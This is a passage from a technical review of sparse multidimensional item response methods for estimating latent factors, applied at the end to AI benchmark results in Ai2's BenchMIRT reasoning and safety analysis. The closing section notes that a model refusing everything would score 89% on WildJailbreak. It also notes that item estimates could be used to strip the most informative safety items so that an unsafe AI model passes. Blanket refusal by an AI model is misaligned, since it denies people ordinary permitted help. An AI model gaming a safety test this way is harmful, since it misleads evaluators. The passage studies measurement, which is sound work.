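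The estimator recovered the sizes of the loadings well before it recovered the pattern of zeros. At a spike rate of 6, the error had already fallen to 0.016, but more than half of the loadings estimated as nonzero were actually zero. The last few steps therefore matter most to someone who wants to read a capability structure off the matrix.

Li and colleagues ran several other methods on the same data. One was a Gibbs sampler with its own spike-and-slab prior, built from normal distributions. The sampler never produces loadings of exactly zero, so they applied a cut-off afterwards. Another was Metropolis–Hastings Robbins–Monro (MHRM), an established algorithm for exploratory fits.

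| Method | Loading error | False discovery rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXL-EM, ten columns | 0.010 | 0.009 | 2,682 s |
| Gibbs sampler, ten factors | 0.018 | 0.542 | 2,385 s |
| Gibbs sampler, five factors | 0.028 | 0.429 | 1,454 s |
| Bifactor model | 0.119 | – | 216 s |
| MHRM | 0.214 | – | 1,848 s |

The comparison with MHRM is a little unfair. MHRM does not favour sparse axes, so it could predict every response well and still have a large loading error. The Gibbs sampler is a fairer comparison because it also favours sparse loadings. PXL-EM clearly outperformed it in recovering the pattern of zeros, but not on speed.

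A bigger reservation is that Li and colleagues drew the true loadings from an Indian buffet process with α = 2, keeping the five strongest columns, and the estimator uses the same family of priors. The simulation therefore shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, which was far from obvious with fewer respondents than items, but it doesn't test what happens when they fail. In a second example, with four factors, Li and colleagues designed the loading pattern themselves and had half the items load on an arbitrary pair of factors, but the true matrix again had many exact zeros. PXL-EM again found the right number of factors and the overlaps between them, while MHRM found no clear structure even when given the correct number of factors.

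They also repeated the five-factor simulation with different numbers of respondents.

| Respondents | Loading error | Error × respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0608 | 6.1 |
| 150 | 0.0202 | 3.0 |
| 250 | 0.0097 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0026 | 2.6 |

With 250 or more respondents, the error is roughly proportional to one over the number of respondents. With 100, the error is about two and a half times what this relationship implies, and estimates are typically off by about 0.25, so the relationship seems to start breaking down between 150 and 100 respondents. Most of the AI benchmark tables described earlier have fewer than 150 rows, and several have fewer than 100.

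### Two school exams

With real data nobody knows the true loadings, so the main check is whether the factors make sense. Li and colleagues analysed the answers of 60,918 Massachusetts students to 21 English items and 32 mathematics items. All 53 items load positively on the first factor. The second factor separates the subjects, with loadings between 0.22 and 0.65 for the mathematics items and no higher than 0.18 for the English ones. Li and colleagues had expected roughly this pattern, because students have to read a mathematics question before they can solve it. Mathematics items should therefore depend on both English and mathematics skills, and English items mostly on English skills.

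The separation is less clean than they describe. They say the English loadings on the second factor are all zero, but 19 of the 21 are small nonzero numbers. The description does fit their 2023 analysis of 2,000 students, where all 21 were exactly zero.

The weaker factors changed more between the two analyses. In the 2023 analysis, 11 of the 32 mathematics items loaded on a third factor, including all three statistics items and none of the 13 geometry items. Li and colleagues suggested that this factor represented rarely tested skills. In the larger analysis, all 13 geometry items loaded on the third factor, while the statistics items loaded more heavily on a fourth. Sample size may not be the only reason for these changes, because the 2023 analysis also set negative loadings to zero. Either way, the first two factors look much more trustworthy than the rest.

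Even those two can be interpreted another way. The 2023 fit has the same lopsided form as the mathematics-and-coding example, with English as the shared factor and mathematics as an extra skill. Li and colleagues also fitted a bifactor model to the same 2,000 students, with a general factor and one further factor for each subject. In that fit, the English items all load on the English factor, at 0.21 to 0.46. The mathematics factor nearly vanishes, with 19 of its 32 loadings negative and only four above 0.1. The general factor is now more or less a mathematics factor, with English as the extra skill.

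Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the bifactor layout doesn't suit the exams. It seems at least as likely that both fits describe the same two correlated skills with their roles reversed. Sparsity doesn't favour their preferred version either. With English as the shared factor, the first two columns need 21 + 2 × 32 = 85 nonzero loadings, whereas with mathematics as the shared factor they would need only 32 + 2 × 21 = 74. Knowing what exams are like makes it plausible that mathematics exams test reading, but the loadings alone don't establish it.

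### A survey with a general factor

The quality-of-life survey is the closest human analogue to a benchmark on which strong AI models tend to do better at everything. Its 35 questions cover seven subdomains of life satisfaction, plus one global question. An earlier bifactor analysis modeled the answers with a general factor and one factor per subdomain. Li and colleagues reduced each answer to a high or low rating and fitted their model to the data from 586 respondents without specifying which question belonged to which subdomain.

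The algorithm found a general factor with loadings between 0.46 and 0.86 on all 35 questions. It recovered six of the seven subdomains: family, finance, health, living situation, safety and social life. It split health into two factors, one for access to medical care and one for physical well-being, a sensible division that the bifactor layout didn't allow. If we treat the bifactor pattern as the truth, the false discovery rate was 0.092 and the false negative rate 0.157. The two fits gave people similar scores, with correlations of 0.98 on the general factor and between 0.89 and 0.98 on the six subdomains.

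This is good evidence that the method can work even when there is a dense general factor. But the survey had about 17 people per question, whereas AI benchmarks usually have many items per model. The survey's specific factors were also strong, with many loadings above 0.5.

The missing subdomain was leisure, whose six questions load only on the general factor. Li and colleagues point out that the two most distinctive leisure questions, about the chance to enjoy time and the amount of fun, come close to asking about general quality of life. All six leisure questions also load more heavily on the general factor here than in the bifactor fit, so the general factor seems to have shifted towards leisure and absorbed it.

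### Why sparsity and a general factor pull against each other

The sparse prior can encourage this kind of shift. Every question already has a nonzero loading in the general column, so tilting that column towards leisure adds no new ones there, but it can set the leisure column's loadings to zero. That lowers the penalty, so the tilted solution scores better overall as long as it fits the responses only slightly worse.

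The column weights make the general column constrain the axes even less, because a column with more nonzero loadings also keeps smaller ones. At the simulation's final rates, a loading of 0.05 has an inclusion probability of 0.90 in a column with weight 0.99, but 0.005 in a column with weight 0.05. The orientation of the axes therefore depends almost entirely on the specific columns.

The estimator has to express correlated abilities through its loadings, as in the mathematics-and-coding example, and the sparsest way to do this depends on the number of skills. Suppose several skills are equally correlated and each has the same number of items. In one exact description, items for the first skill load on one factor, items for the second on two, items for the third on three, and so on. Another uses a general factor and one specific factor per skill, so every item has two loadings.

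| Skills | Loadings per item, built up in steps | Loadings per item, general plus specific |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |

The lopsided description is sparser with two skills, and the general-plus-specific description is sparser with four or more. This may be why the exams produced one pattern and the survey the other. In a benchmark with two or three broad skills, we should be wary of a factor that looks like a prerequisite for everything else. If a skill has no factor of its own, that may be only because the general factor has moved towards that skill.

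In a third human data set, two similar ratings were enough to produce a factor. Li and colleagues extended the method to graded answers and applied it to cortical thickness in 16 brain regions, together with 51 psychiatric symptom ratings. One factor loaded positively on all 16 brain measurements and weakly negatively on most symptoms, much like the general factor in an earlier bifactor study. The tenth factor had only two nonzero loadings, −0.63 on "reduced sleep" from a depression scale and −0.71 on "sleep" from a mania scale. These two ratings overlap, so they remain correlated after accounting for the broader factors. Benchmarks with near-duplicate items could produce many such factors, and the algorithm would count each as a dimension.

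### Three theorems

Li and colleagues also prove three results about their statistical model. The first concerns the rotation problem. Let l_k be the row of the first nonzero loading in column k. The matrix has generalised lower triangular form if each column starts further down than the one before it:

l_1 < l_2 < … < l_K

For a loading matrix of this form, the distribution of responses determines the loadings, provided that it also determines the intercepts. The item in row l_1 loads only on the first factor, so rotating the first axis would give it a loading on another factor, which this form does not allow. The same argument then fixes the second axis, and so on.

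The result depends on the order of the items. The description with mathematics as the shared factor has the required form if the mathematics items come first, and the one with coding as the shared factor has it if the coding items come first. Each is unique for its own order, so the theorem doesn't establish which skill is the basic one. A bifactor matrix has the required form only if some item loads on the general factor alone. The survey's global question is such an item in the bifactor fit, but a benchmark may not have one.

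The other two results are asymptotic: they describe what happens as the numbers of respondents N and items J grow together, with more items than respondents. Let k₀ be the true number of factors and S the largest number of items that load on any one of them. Write Π(· | Y) for the posterior probability given the responses, and E for the average over possible data sets. Then, for some constant C₀,

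E[Π(K > C₀ k₀ S | Y)] → 0

Here K is the number of factors under the posterior. The posterior eventually puts almost no probability on more than C₀k₀S factors, which is a much weaker guarantee than finding the right number. With five factors and 200 items on the factor with the most items, the theorem rules out only numbers above 1,000 C₀.

The third result says that the posterior concentrates near the truth at a certain rate:

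E[Π(H(B, B₀) > C √(k₀ S (log J)² / N) | Y)] → 0

B₀ is the true loading matrix, C is another constant, and H is the Hellinger distance between the response distributions that two loading matrices imply. H ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to √2 (about 1.41). Rotating the axes doesn't change the response distribution, so a fit can be at distance 0 from B₀ and still have the wrong axes. We therefore also need the identification result to draw conclusions about the loadings.

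Both theorems concern the full posterior distribution, but PXL-EM returns only a single peak, so they offer no guarantee if the algorithm gets stuck at a poor one.

### The conditions at benchmark size

One study of safety benchmarks has a response matrix with 134 AI models and 5,055 items. Li and colleagues don't consider a case like this, but the calculation below puts its dimensions into their formulas, assuming three factors with 1,000 items each. It is an illustration, not a published result. For comparison, the middle column applies the same formulas to the five-factor simulation, using the 233 items expected on the first factor under the prior.

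| Quantity | Simulation (250 × 350) | Safety benchmarks (134 × 5,055) |
|---|---|---|
| √(k₀ S (log J)² / N), which must tend to zero | 13 | 40 |
| Upper bound on the number of factors | 1,165 C₀ | 3,000 C₀ |
| Spike rate required for the first column | 260,000 | 6.8 million |

The distance can't exceed 1.41, so a value of 40 is useless as a bound unless the unknown constant C is tiny. Bringing the value down to 1 would take about 218,000 AI models. Having fewer items per factor wouldn't help enough, since the value would still be about 1.3 with only one item on each factor. With a general factor on all 5,055 items, it would rise to about 91.

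The theorems also assume a prior with α = 1/J, under which the expected number of items on the first factor is about one in this case. The prior probability that the first column's weight exceeds one half is about 1 in 7,300, so a general factor is very unlikely under this prior. The algorithm is less restrictive, because it estimates the column weights from the loadings and α has little direct influence.

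The spike rates the theorems require are even further from practice. Column k needs a rate of at least 2J²k³N/S, which is 6.8 million for the first column and 185 million for the third. Li and colleagues stopped at 40 in the simulation and the survey. At 6.8 million, PXL-EM couldn't move any loading away from zero, because with 134 AI models the slope of the log-likelihood at a zero loading is at most about 85.

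For the slab, the theorems require a rate below e^(−2), or about 0.135, which corresponds to an average loading above 7. That is far larger than any loading in the exams or the survey. A lower rate also makes the slab flatter, and *On Posterior Consistency of Bayesian Factor Models in High Dimensions* shows that, in a factor model with continuous data, the loadings in posterior samples can grow without bound as the slab becomes flatter.

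The estimator may still work on the safety benchmarks. Meeting the theorems' conditions is sufficient for the guarantees to hold, but the method may also work when the data and settings don't meet them. In the simulation, the value of 13 is also far too large for a useful bound, the spike rate was thousands of times too low and the slab rate of 0.5 was too high, yet the algorithm recovered almost the whole pattern. The exams and the survey fall outside the theorems too, because they have more respondents than items.

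The theorems give no reason to expect the estimator to succeed or fail on a table of this size, so simulations are needed. A useful simulation would have about 134 respondents, thousands of items, a general factor and correlated skills. Li and colleagues report errors for 100 to 1,000 respondents, but always with 350 items and true loadings drawn from the Indian buffet process.

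## Other ways to estimate sparse loadings and choose the number of factors

PXL-EM sets some loadings to zero and chooses the number of factors in the same fit, while most other methods do only one of these. Using a penalised likelihood usually requires choosing the number of factors first. Analysts who choose that number with a criterion still have to find interpretable axes afterwards.

### Penalised likelihood

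The most direct approach is to fit the logistic MIRT equation and subtract a penalty on the absolute loadings. Sun and co-authors introduced it in 2016, and Shang, Xu and colleagues, in *Accelerating L1-penalized expectation maximization algorithm for latent variable selection*, made it faster. Their estimates maximise

ℓ(B, d, Ω) − η Σ_j Σ_k |B_jk|

Here ℓ is the marginal log-likelihood, which averages over each test-taker's possible abilities. Ω is the matrix of correlations between factors, and η is the penalty weight. They try a range of values for η and keep the one that gives the lowest BIC.

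Unlike PXL-EM, this method lets the factors correlate, but the analyst has to specify an anchor item for each factor, meaning an item that loads only on that factor. With K factors, the anchors set K(K − 1) loadings to zero, which equals the number of degrees of freedom that correlated axes still have once their variances are fixed. The anchors are therefore enough to fix the axes, and the penalty only determines which other loadings are zero.

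In the mathematics-and-coding example, using algebra and debugging as anchors leaves only the solution with loadings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a factor correlation of 0.8. This determines which skill is the "shared" one, which sparsity alone did not. But if debugging also requires some mathematics, the factor labelled coding will be a blend of coding and mathematics, and the model will fit the responses just as well.

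Averaging over abilities takes the most computing time. The algorithm does this on a grid, and with 11 values per factor the grid has 1,331 points for three factors, 161,051 for five and about 26 billion for ten. Sun and co-authors ran each item's regression on every combination of test-taker and grid point. Shang and colleagues add up the test-takers with the same result on an item, so the regression needs only two rows per grid point. With 1,000 simulated test-takers, 40 items and three factors, this cut the time from 6,553 seconds to 114 without changing the estimates.

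They also checked accuracy with 500 and 1,000 test-takers. Their method recovered the pattern of zeros better than an ordinary exploratory fit with any cut-off they used between 0.30 and 0.70. This was an easy case, though, because the true factors correlated at only 0.1. *Computation for Latent Variable Model Estimation* describes a harder simulation with five factors correlated at 0.4 and 80 items, 30 of which load on two or three factors. It has 1,000 to 4,000 test-takers, so it is no closer in shape to an AI benchmark.

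Shang and colleagues also fitted their model to real data, the answers of 754 Canadian women to 52 yes/no questions from the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. The questionnaire is designed to measure three traits: psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism. Most questions loaded only on their intended trait. Some of the exceptions make sense. For example, "Do you often feel lonely?" is meant to measure neuroticism but also loaded on extraversion.

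Two variants change the penalty. Xu, Shang and colleagues, in *Latent variable selection in multidimensional item response theory models*, minimise BIC directly, which amounts to penalising the number of nonzero loadings instead of their sizes. According to Shang and colleagues, this is much faster than the original algorithm but still takes about an hour with four factors. Shimmura and Suzuki (2023), in *Estimation of a Simple Structure in a Multidimensional IRT Model*, penalise products of loadings on the same item, so an item with a single nonzero loading incurs no penalty. They report that this works better than the absolute-value penalty when there are few test-takers. That seems promising for AI data, although a method that gives each item one factor cannot include a general factor alongside specific ones.

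### Faster approximations

*Regularized Variational Estimation for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (Cho, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the grid with a normal approximation to each test-taker's distribution of abilities. This approximation gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood that is much easier to maximise than the log-likelihood itself. The method subtracts the penalty from this bound.

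They prefer the adaptive LASSO, which weights the penalty on each loading based on a preliminary estimate of that loading. The weight is usually one over the size of the estimate, so a loading first estimated at 0.1 gets ten times the penalty of one estimated at 1. This serves the same purpose as the spike and slab, but the weights stay fixed as the loading estimates change. Cho and colleagues found that it recovered the loading pattern more accurately than a uniform penalty.

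They also allow for guessing, which matters for multiple-choice benchmarks:

P(Y_ij = 1) = c_j + (1 − c_j) σ(B_j'θ_i + d_j)

For a question with four options, c_j would be about 0.25 if an AI model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. The method was applied to mathematics and science tests from a large American school study.

Hijikata, Oka and Okada (2024), in *Sparse Bayesian joint modal estimation for exploratory item factor analysis*, search for the jointly most probable abilities, loadings and intercepts, without any averaging. The algorithm improves each of the three in turn. After every update to the loadings, it moves each loading towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero if it would cross. If the amount is 0.02, a loading of 0.015 becomes 0 and a loading of 0.5 becomes 0.48.

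The analyst sets the number of factors and their correlations in advance, then uses cross-validation to choose one penalty for all loadings. The calculations for different test-takers and items can run in parallel, and the algorithm skips missing responses.

Cho and colleagues warn that joint estimation can be less accurate than averaging over abilities. One reason is that a person's abilities are usually estimated from a few dozen answers. This should be less of a problem for AI models, which have often answered thousands of items, though long benchmarks don't help estimate the loadings.

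### Probabilities for individual loadings

All the methods so far return a single loading matrix. A sampler could instead estimate the probability that each loading differs from zero, but it would have to move between statistical models with different numbers of parameters. The standard method for this, reversible-jump Markov chain Monte Carlo, is hard to set up. In *Reversible Jump MCMC With No Regrets*, van den Bergh, Clyde and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler alternative that keeps every loading in the sampler at all times and gives each one a switch. A loading is exactly zero when its switch is off and can take any other value when it is on.

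At each step the sampler flips one switch. If this turns a loading off, the loading becomes zero. If it turns a loading on, the sampler draws a trial value b from a normal distribution with density q, and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(new | Y) / [p(old | Y) q(b)])

where p(new | Y) and p(old | Y) are the posterior densities with and without the loading. The share of draws in which a switch is on estimates the probability that the loading belongs in the model. In a regression with ten predictors, van den Bergh and colleagues could check these probabilities against an exact calculation over all 1,024 possible regressions. They agreed to within 0.001.

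They then applied the sampler to 279 health-care workers' answers to 15 questions about stigma towards people with mental distress. They fixed the number of factors at three and set the loadings above the diagonal to zero, which left 39 loadings to switch on or off and about 550 billion possible patterns. When they kept the loadings with a probability above one half of being switched on, items loaded on more factors than the questionnaire's designers had intended.

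This sampler does not estimate the number of factors. The three diagonal loadings are always included, and their prior keeps them away from zero to stop the axes from rotating again, so no factor can drop out.

The number of switches is another concern, since MMLU-Pro with three factors would need 36,765. In the regression example, each pass was equivalent to 1.3 independent draws for the age switch but only 0.026 for the switch on one of the blood measurements. Van den Bergh and colleagues suggest flipping several switches together when parameters depend strongly on each other.

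### Priors that shrink whole columns

Other Bayesian methods count factors by starting with too many columns and shrinking the surplus ones. An early example is the multiplicative gamma process, which Bhattacharya and Dunson proposed in 2011. As Grushanina describes it, each loading has a normal prior with mean zero and precision (one over the variance) φ_jk τ_k, where φ_jk is specific to the loading and τ_k to the column:

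τ_k = δ_1 × δ_2 × … × δ_k

The δs are drawn from gamma distributions. If the first has mean 2 and the others have mean 3, the expected τ is 2 in the first column and 162 in the fifth. When φ_jk is 1, those precisions give typical loadings of 0.71 and 0.08.

The shrinkage increases from one column to the next only on average. With these settings and a rate of 1, a later δ falls below 1 about 8% of the time, and that column is then shrunk less than the one before it. Legramanti, Durante and Dunson (2020), in *Bayesian cumulative shrinkage for infinite factorizations*, point to a deeper problem. The same settings also control the loadings in the real columns, so shrinking surplus columns harder can shrink real loadings too much.

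The sampler deletes columns whose loadings are nearly all close to zero and adds a new column when it finds none to delete. Grushanina tested it on continuous data with 100 observations, using ten simulated data sets for each row below.

| Variables | True factors | Estimated factors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 8 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 15 | 19.8 |
| 150 | 25 | 5.0 |

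The first five rows fit the process's reputation for overestimating the number of factors, which Frühwirth-Schnatter (2023) describes in *Generalized Cumulative Shrinkage Process Priors with Applications to Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis*. The last row is the only one with more variables than observations, as in most AI benchmark tables, and the process found only 5 of its 25 factors. I would not rely heavily on this one row, because 25 factors is a lot to find in 100 observations and Grushanina used different sampler settings for it. Still, it would be unsafe to treat the process's estimate as an upper limit on the number of factors in benchmark data.

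Legramanti and colleagues designed the cumulative shrinkage process to avoid these problems. Each column has its own variance. With probability π_k this variance takes a fixed value close to zero (the spike), and otherwise it comes from a broad distribution (the slab). The spike probability grows from column to column, and its expected value is

E(π_k) = 1 − (α/(1 + α))^k

With α = 5, the expected spike probability is 0.17 for the first column, 0.60 for the fifth and 0.97 for the twentieth. α is also the prior expected number of active columns, and changing it doesn't affect the slab. The sampler's draws also give a probability for each number of factors.

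The cumulative shrinkage process has the same column probabilities as the Indian buffet process, as Frühwirth-Schnatter notes. But while Li and colleagues have a switch for each loading, the cumulative shrinkage process has one for each column, so an active column can have nonzero loadings on all items. Loadings in inactive columns are close to zero but not exactly zero, because a small positive variance helps the sampler move. According to work that Frühwirth-Schnatter cites, the choice of this variance can strongly affect the results.

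Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient adaptive dimension selection algorithm for multidimensional probit graded response models*, extend Legramanti and colleagues' idea from continuous data to answers in ordered categories, such as partial credit. For each answer, their sampler draws a hidden continuous value consistent with the observed category. Given these values, updating the loadings and abilities is ordinary linear regression. The sampler then updates the column variances and adjusts the number of columns.

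They also treat the first column separately. The expected probability that column k is active is

1/(1 + κ) × (1/(1 + a))^(k − 1)

With κ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, this is 0.91 for the first column, 0.61 for the second and 0.02 for the tenth. A small κ thus protects a dominant first factor, which seems sensible for benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues report that their method accurately recovered the number of factors in simulations, without fitting a separate model for each candidate number.

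The prior favors solutions in which the early columns explain as much variation as possible. In the mathematics-and-coding example, the result would probably be a general factor and a contrast between the two skills. This is fine for counting factors, but an analyst who wants separate mathematics and coding factors would still have to rotate the solution.

### A criterion based on the joint likelihood

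Chen and Li (2020), in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, take a simpler route. They fit the statistical model with one factor, two factors and so on, estimating abilities and loadings jointly, and choose the K that minimises

JIC(K) = −2ℓ_K + K max(N, J) ln(n / max(N, J))

where ℓ_K is the maximised joint log-likelihood and n is the number of observed responses. For a complete table with more items than AI models, each further factor costs J ln N. To be worth adding, it has to raise the log-likelihood by half of that, which works out at

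ln N / (2N)

per response. The number of items has dropped out. With 48 AI models the required gain is 0.040 per response, with 100 it is 0.023, and with 1,000 it is 0.003.

For MMLU-Pro, the penalty per factor is about 47,400. Suppose a skill affects 500 of the 12,257 items, with a loading of 1 on each. The variance of a pass/fail result is at most 1/4, so by a rough calculation the skill adds at most 500 × 48 × 1/4 = 6,000 to twice the log-likelihood. Fitting noise adds more, but probably not enough to exceed the penalty, so the criterion would likely miss this skill.

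Chen and Li prove that the criterion finds the right number of factors with probability tending to 1 as N and J both grow. They also assume that every real factor stands out from the noise and that every cell of the table has a reasonable chance of being observed. The gaps in LiveCodeBench's table violate the last assumption. On Eysenck's questionnaire, the criterion found the three intended factors.

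### How the methods compare

The last column gives respondents × items where the tests have clear sizes, from the smallest to the largest.

| Method | Exact zeros | Uncertainty about the number of factors | Correlated factors | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXL-EM (Li and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | 100 × 350 to 60,918 × 53 |
| L1 penalty (Shang and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | 500 × 40 to 1,000 × 40 |
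| Variational (Cho and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | School mathematics and science tests |
| Joint modal (Hijikata and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, set in advance | Large personality survey |
| Switching sampler (van den Bergh and colleagues) | Yes, in each draw | No | No | 279 × 15 |
| Multiplicative gamma process (Grushanina) | No | Yes | No | 100 × 6 to 100 × 150, continuous |
| Cumulative shrinkage (Legramanti and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Personality data, continuous |
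| Adaptive sampler (Zhou and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Psychological questionnaires |
| Joint-likelihood criterion (Chen and Li) | No | No | Unrestricted | Eysenck's questionnaire |

None of these methods combines loadings of exactly zero, correlated factors and a probability for each number of factors. An analyst could count the factors with the adaptive sampler and then estimate sparse loadings with an L1 penalty, but the second step would treat the count as certain. Sample size is also a concern, because even Shang and colleagues' smallest simulation has more than three times as many respondents as there are AI models in the largest benchmark table listed earlier.

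### Is there a true number of factors?

Proofs that a method finds the right number of factors assume the fitted equation is correct. Suppose instead that AI models differ in a single ability θ and guess on four-option questions, so the chance of a pass is 0.25 + 0.75σ(θ + d). The table shows the log-odds of a pass, ln(p/(1 − p)), for an easy item with d = 2 and a hard one with d = −2.

| Ability | Easy item | Hard item |
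|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.51 | −1.03 |
| 0 | 2.32 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 4.29 | 0.51 |

Logistic MIRT without a guessing term treats the log-odds as a weighted sum of abilities. With one factor, any rise in ability must increase the hard item's log-odds by a fixed multiple of the easy item's increase. Here the multiple is 0.20 as ability rises from −2 to 0 and 0.60 as it rises from 0 to 2, so a one-factor fit can't be exact and a second factor improves it. That factor would separate hard items from easy ones, and an analyst might name it "advanced reasoning", although the AI models differ in only one ability. Cho and colleagues' guessing term would remove this factor, but items that need two skills at once could create others like it.

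Chen and Li's argument against surplus factors assumes that the equation is right. If it is, a surplus factor only fits noise, and its gain grows in proportion to N or J, whichever is larger. If the equation is wrong, a surplus factor can slightly improve the prediction for every response, and the gain grows with N × J. For an improvement of 0.01 per response, by the formula above and ignoring noise, the criterion would reject the factor with 100 AI models and accept it with 300. For an improvement of 0.001, it would take about 4,200 AI models for the criterion to accept the factor. The estimated number of factors would therefore rise as the leaderboard grew, even if the new AI models were no more varied than the old ones.

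Bayesian priors probably have the same weakness, because the evidence for a surplus factor grows with the number of responses while the prior odds against that factor stay fixed.

One reply is that small surplus factors don't matter. The psychometrician William Stout made this precise by defining essential dimensionality as the smallest number of abilities for which the average absolute covariance between two items, given those abilities, approaches zero as the test gets longer. Suppose every five questions share a reading passage. Then 4% of item pairs share a passage in a test of 100 items, but only 0.04% do in a test of 10,000, so the passages don't count as dimensions. A coding skill that affects half the items does count, because it affects both items in a quarter of all pairs however long the test is.

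The definition also works for the guessing example, because it doesn't require a logistic curve. Guesses on different items are independent given θ, so the essential dimensionality is one.

It is harder to apply to AI benchmarks because, with 48 AI models, the chance correlations between unrelated items don't shrink as the test gets longer. The definition also equates importance with the share of items affected, so it would treat a dangerous capability that shows up in 20 of 12,257 questions as negligible, however much that capability mattered to the people running the evaluation. Knowing which items each additional factor helps to predict, and by how much, would be more useful to them than a single number of factors.

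## Two factors in sixteen benchmarks: Ai2's BenchMIRT

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies MIRT to 16 benchmarks at once to find which factor each item depends on. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, collected the results of 100 open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, on more than 34,000 items. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from the suite Ai2 uses to test the safety of its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 fitted the MIRT model without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The fit produced two dominant factors, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

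An earlier Ai2 project, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), estimated a single ability for each AI model and used it to pick the most informative items. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, this method used fifty times fewer items than random selection and gave more valid and steadier scores during training. But a statistical model with one ability can't distinguish an item that depends on reasoning from one that depends on safety.

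Ai2's announcement describes BenchMIRT only in outline. Each AI model gets a strength on each factor, and each item gets a difficulty and a measure of how well it separates strong AI models from weak ones. The announcement doesn't name the estimator or mention any penalty or prior, and it doesn't explain how Ai2 settled on two factors or fixed their axes. Ai2 has published the trained statistical model, so other researchers can examine its parameters.

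### How the factors relate to each benchmark

Ai2 correlated the two estimated abilities with the AI models' scores on each benchmark. These are the results for eight of the 16.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BBH | Success on hard reasoning tasks | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| MATH | Success on mathematics problems | 0.70 | −0.41 |
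| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing unsafe requests but not safe ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

HarmBench's correlation in the safety column is negative, so AI models that do better on HarmBench have lower values on the safety factor. A factor's sign is arbitrary, and flipping it here changes the correlation to 0.90 for HarmBench and 0.21 for MMLU-Pro. From here on, the safety values use the flipped sign.

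WMDP correlates negatively with reasoning, while the other seven benchmarks in the table correlate positively. Flipping a column can't explain this, because it would reverse all eight signs. The negative correlation comes from the scoring rule, not a faulty answer key. WMDP asks about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone do harm, and a model scores well by refusing or failing to answer. A weak model can therefore get a high score because it doesn't know the answers.

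BBQ is the more surprising case, since people usually group it with safety benchmarks. General reasoning accounts for about 72% of the variation in BBQ scores (0.85 squared), and safety for less than 1%. One BBQ item describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model has to keep track of who is who and rely on the evidence given. Ai2 concludes that a low BBQ score may partly reflect weak reasoning.

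However, factors only describe differences between the AI models in the table. If all 100 had received equally good training against stereotypes, the remaining differences in BBQ scores would come from reasoning, even if BBQ were very good at detecting biased AI models. So the result only shows what separated these 100 AI models on BBQ, which may not be everything BBQ can measure.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, also found that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with one another. For example, the bias benchmark CALM correlated at 0.57 with EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark. But two separate abilities, one for each benchmark, predicted responses to individual items better than one shared ability did. Two scores can therefore correlate without measuring the same thing. BBQ's correlation of 0.85 is much stronger,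 but its item loadings would still be better evidence of what it measures than its total score's correlation.

Loadings and correlations can differ because the abilities may be correlated. Suppose HarmBench depended only on safety, and safety and reasoning correlated at 0.35 across the AI models. HarmBench's correlation of 0.90 with safety would then give it a correlation with reasoning of 0.90 × 0.35, or about 0.32, which is the published value. Correlated abilities can't be the whole explanation, though, because StrongReject, another benchmark of harmful requests, correlates with safety at 0.84 but with reasoning at −0.16. The two benchmarks' items must differ in some way.

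### Items that differ from the rest of their benchmark

The item estimates also show differences within benchmarks. WildJailbreak has 2,250 items, of which 250 are harmless requests that test whether an AI model refuses too often. Ai2 found that the harmful items are associated with the safety factor and the harmless ones more with general reasoning. The average score doesn't show this difference. If every item counts equally, an AI model that refuses everything passes all 2,000 harmful items and scores 89%.

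HarmBench has a similar exception. Its direct requests, such as one for a phishing email, and its requests with extra context align with the safety factor. Its copyright items, which ask for things like the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", align more with the general reasoning factor. Stewart and colleagues also found that the copyright items differ from the others, possibly because an AI model can reproduce lyrics only if it remembers them. A weak model may therefore pass because it doesn't know them, as on WMDP.

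Item-level loadings are most useful here. An evaluator who wants to measure safety could report the copyright items separately, and one worried about excessive refusals could do the same with the harmless WildJailbreak items.

The loadings could also help check whether the safety factor is really a general readiness to refuse. If it is, AI models that score high on it would pass more harmful items and fail more harmless ones, so the two kinds of item would have loadings of opposite sign. If the factor is instead the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, both kinds should have loadings of the same sign. Ai2 describes the harmless items as closer to reasoning, but this doesn't settle the question, because they could still have a smaller loading on safety with either sign.

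Two factors may also be too few for these small groups. In a table of this size, a third factor would meet Chen and Li's criterion only if it raised twice the log-likelihood by about 157,000. By the same rough calculation as for MMLU-Pro, a skill that affected only the 250 harmless items would raise it by about 6,250. A two-factor statistical model has to describe such items using general reasoning and safety, and they may lean towards general reasoning only because it is a slightly better substitute for the missing factor.

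Ai2 also used the estimates to shorten the benchmarks. It kept the items that best separated strong AI models from weak ones, while preserving a mix of difficulties. With 10% of the items, the AI models' ranking on each factor was nearly the same as with the full benchmarks, and with 50% it was often even closer. Ai2 tested this on the same benchmarks it had used to fit BenchMIRT, so the result doesn't show how well the method would shorten a new one. Ai2 warns that someone could also use the estimates to remove the most informative safety items and produce a test that an unsafe AI model could pass.

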